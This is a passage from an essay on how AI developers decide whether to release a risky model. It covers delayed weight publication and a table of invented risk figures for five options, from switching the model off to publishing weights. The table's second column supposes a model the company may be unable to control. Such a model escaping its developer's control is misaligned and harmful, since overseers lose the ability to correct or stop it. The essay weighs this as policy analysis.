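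A developer that withholds a model's weights can publish them later. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by about five to 22 months, depending on the task. A delay like this lets the developer learn from real use and gives defenders time to prepare. But it also leaves researchers and small companies permanently behind, which is Brooks's main complaint, so a developer should say what evidence would be enough for it to publish. While serious doubt remains, the safer course is to offer access through servers and keep the weights private, because a mistaken refusal to publish is much easier to reverse than a mistaken publication.

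### One model, five options

A single model can raise all these problems at once. Suppose the Monday model might be able to break into well-defended networks, and a rival will release a similar one in three months. The company estimates the chance of a grave attack or accident over the next year under each option. The numbers are invented. The last column adds one percentage point wherever the company keeps running a model it may be unable to control.

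| Option | Company can control the model | Control is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Switch it off | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Internal use only | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Access for vetted defenders | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| General access with filters | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Published weights | 5.0% | 6.0% |

All five options carry some risk of grave harm, so a rule against all such risks would forbid every option. This is the paralysis objection again. Pope Clement's wording, that in doubt we should choose the safer path, still lets us choose. If the company can control the model, it should give it to the defenders. If it can't, it should switch the model off, although the defenders will then be less prepared for the rival's release.

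If the company followed the later wording, that "the safer way is not to act at all", it would switch the model off in both cases. When the company can control the model, switching it off would leave the public with a 2 percent chance of a grave attack, which the company could have lowered to 1.2 percent.
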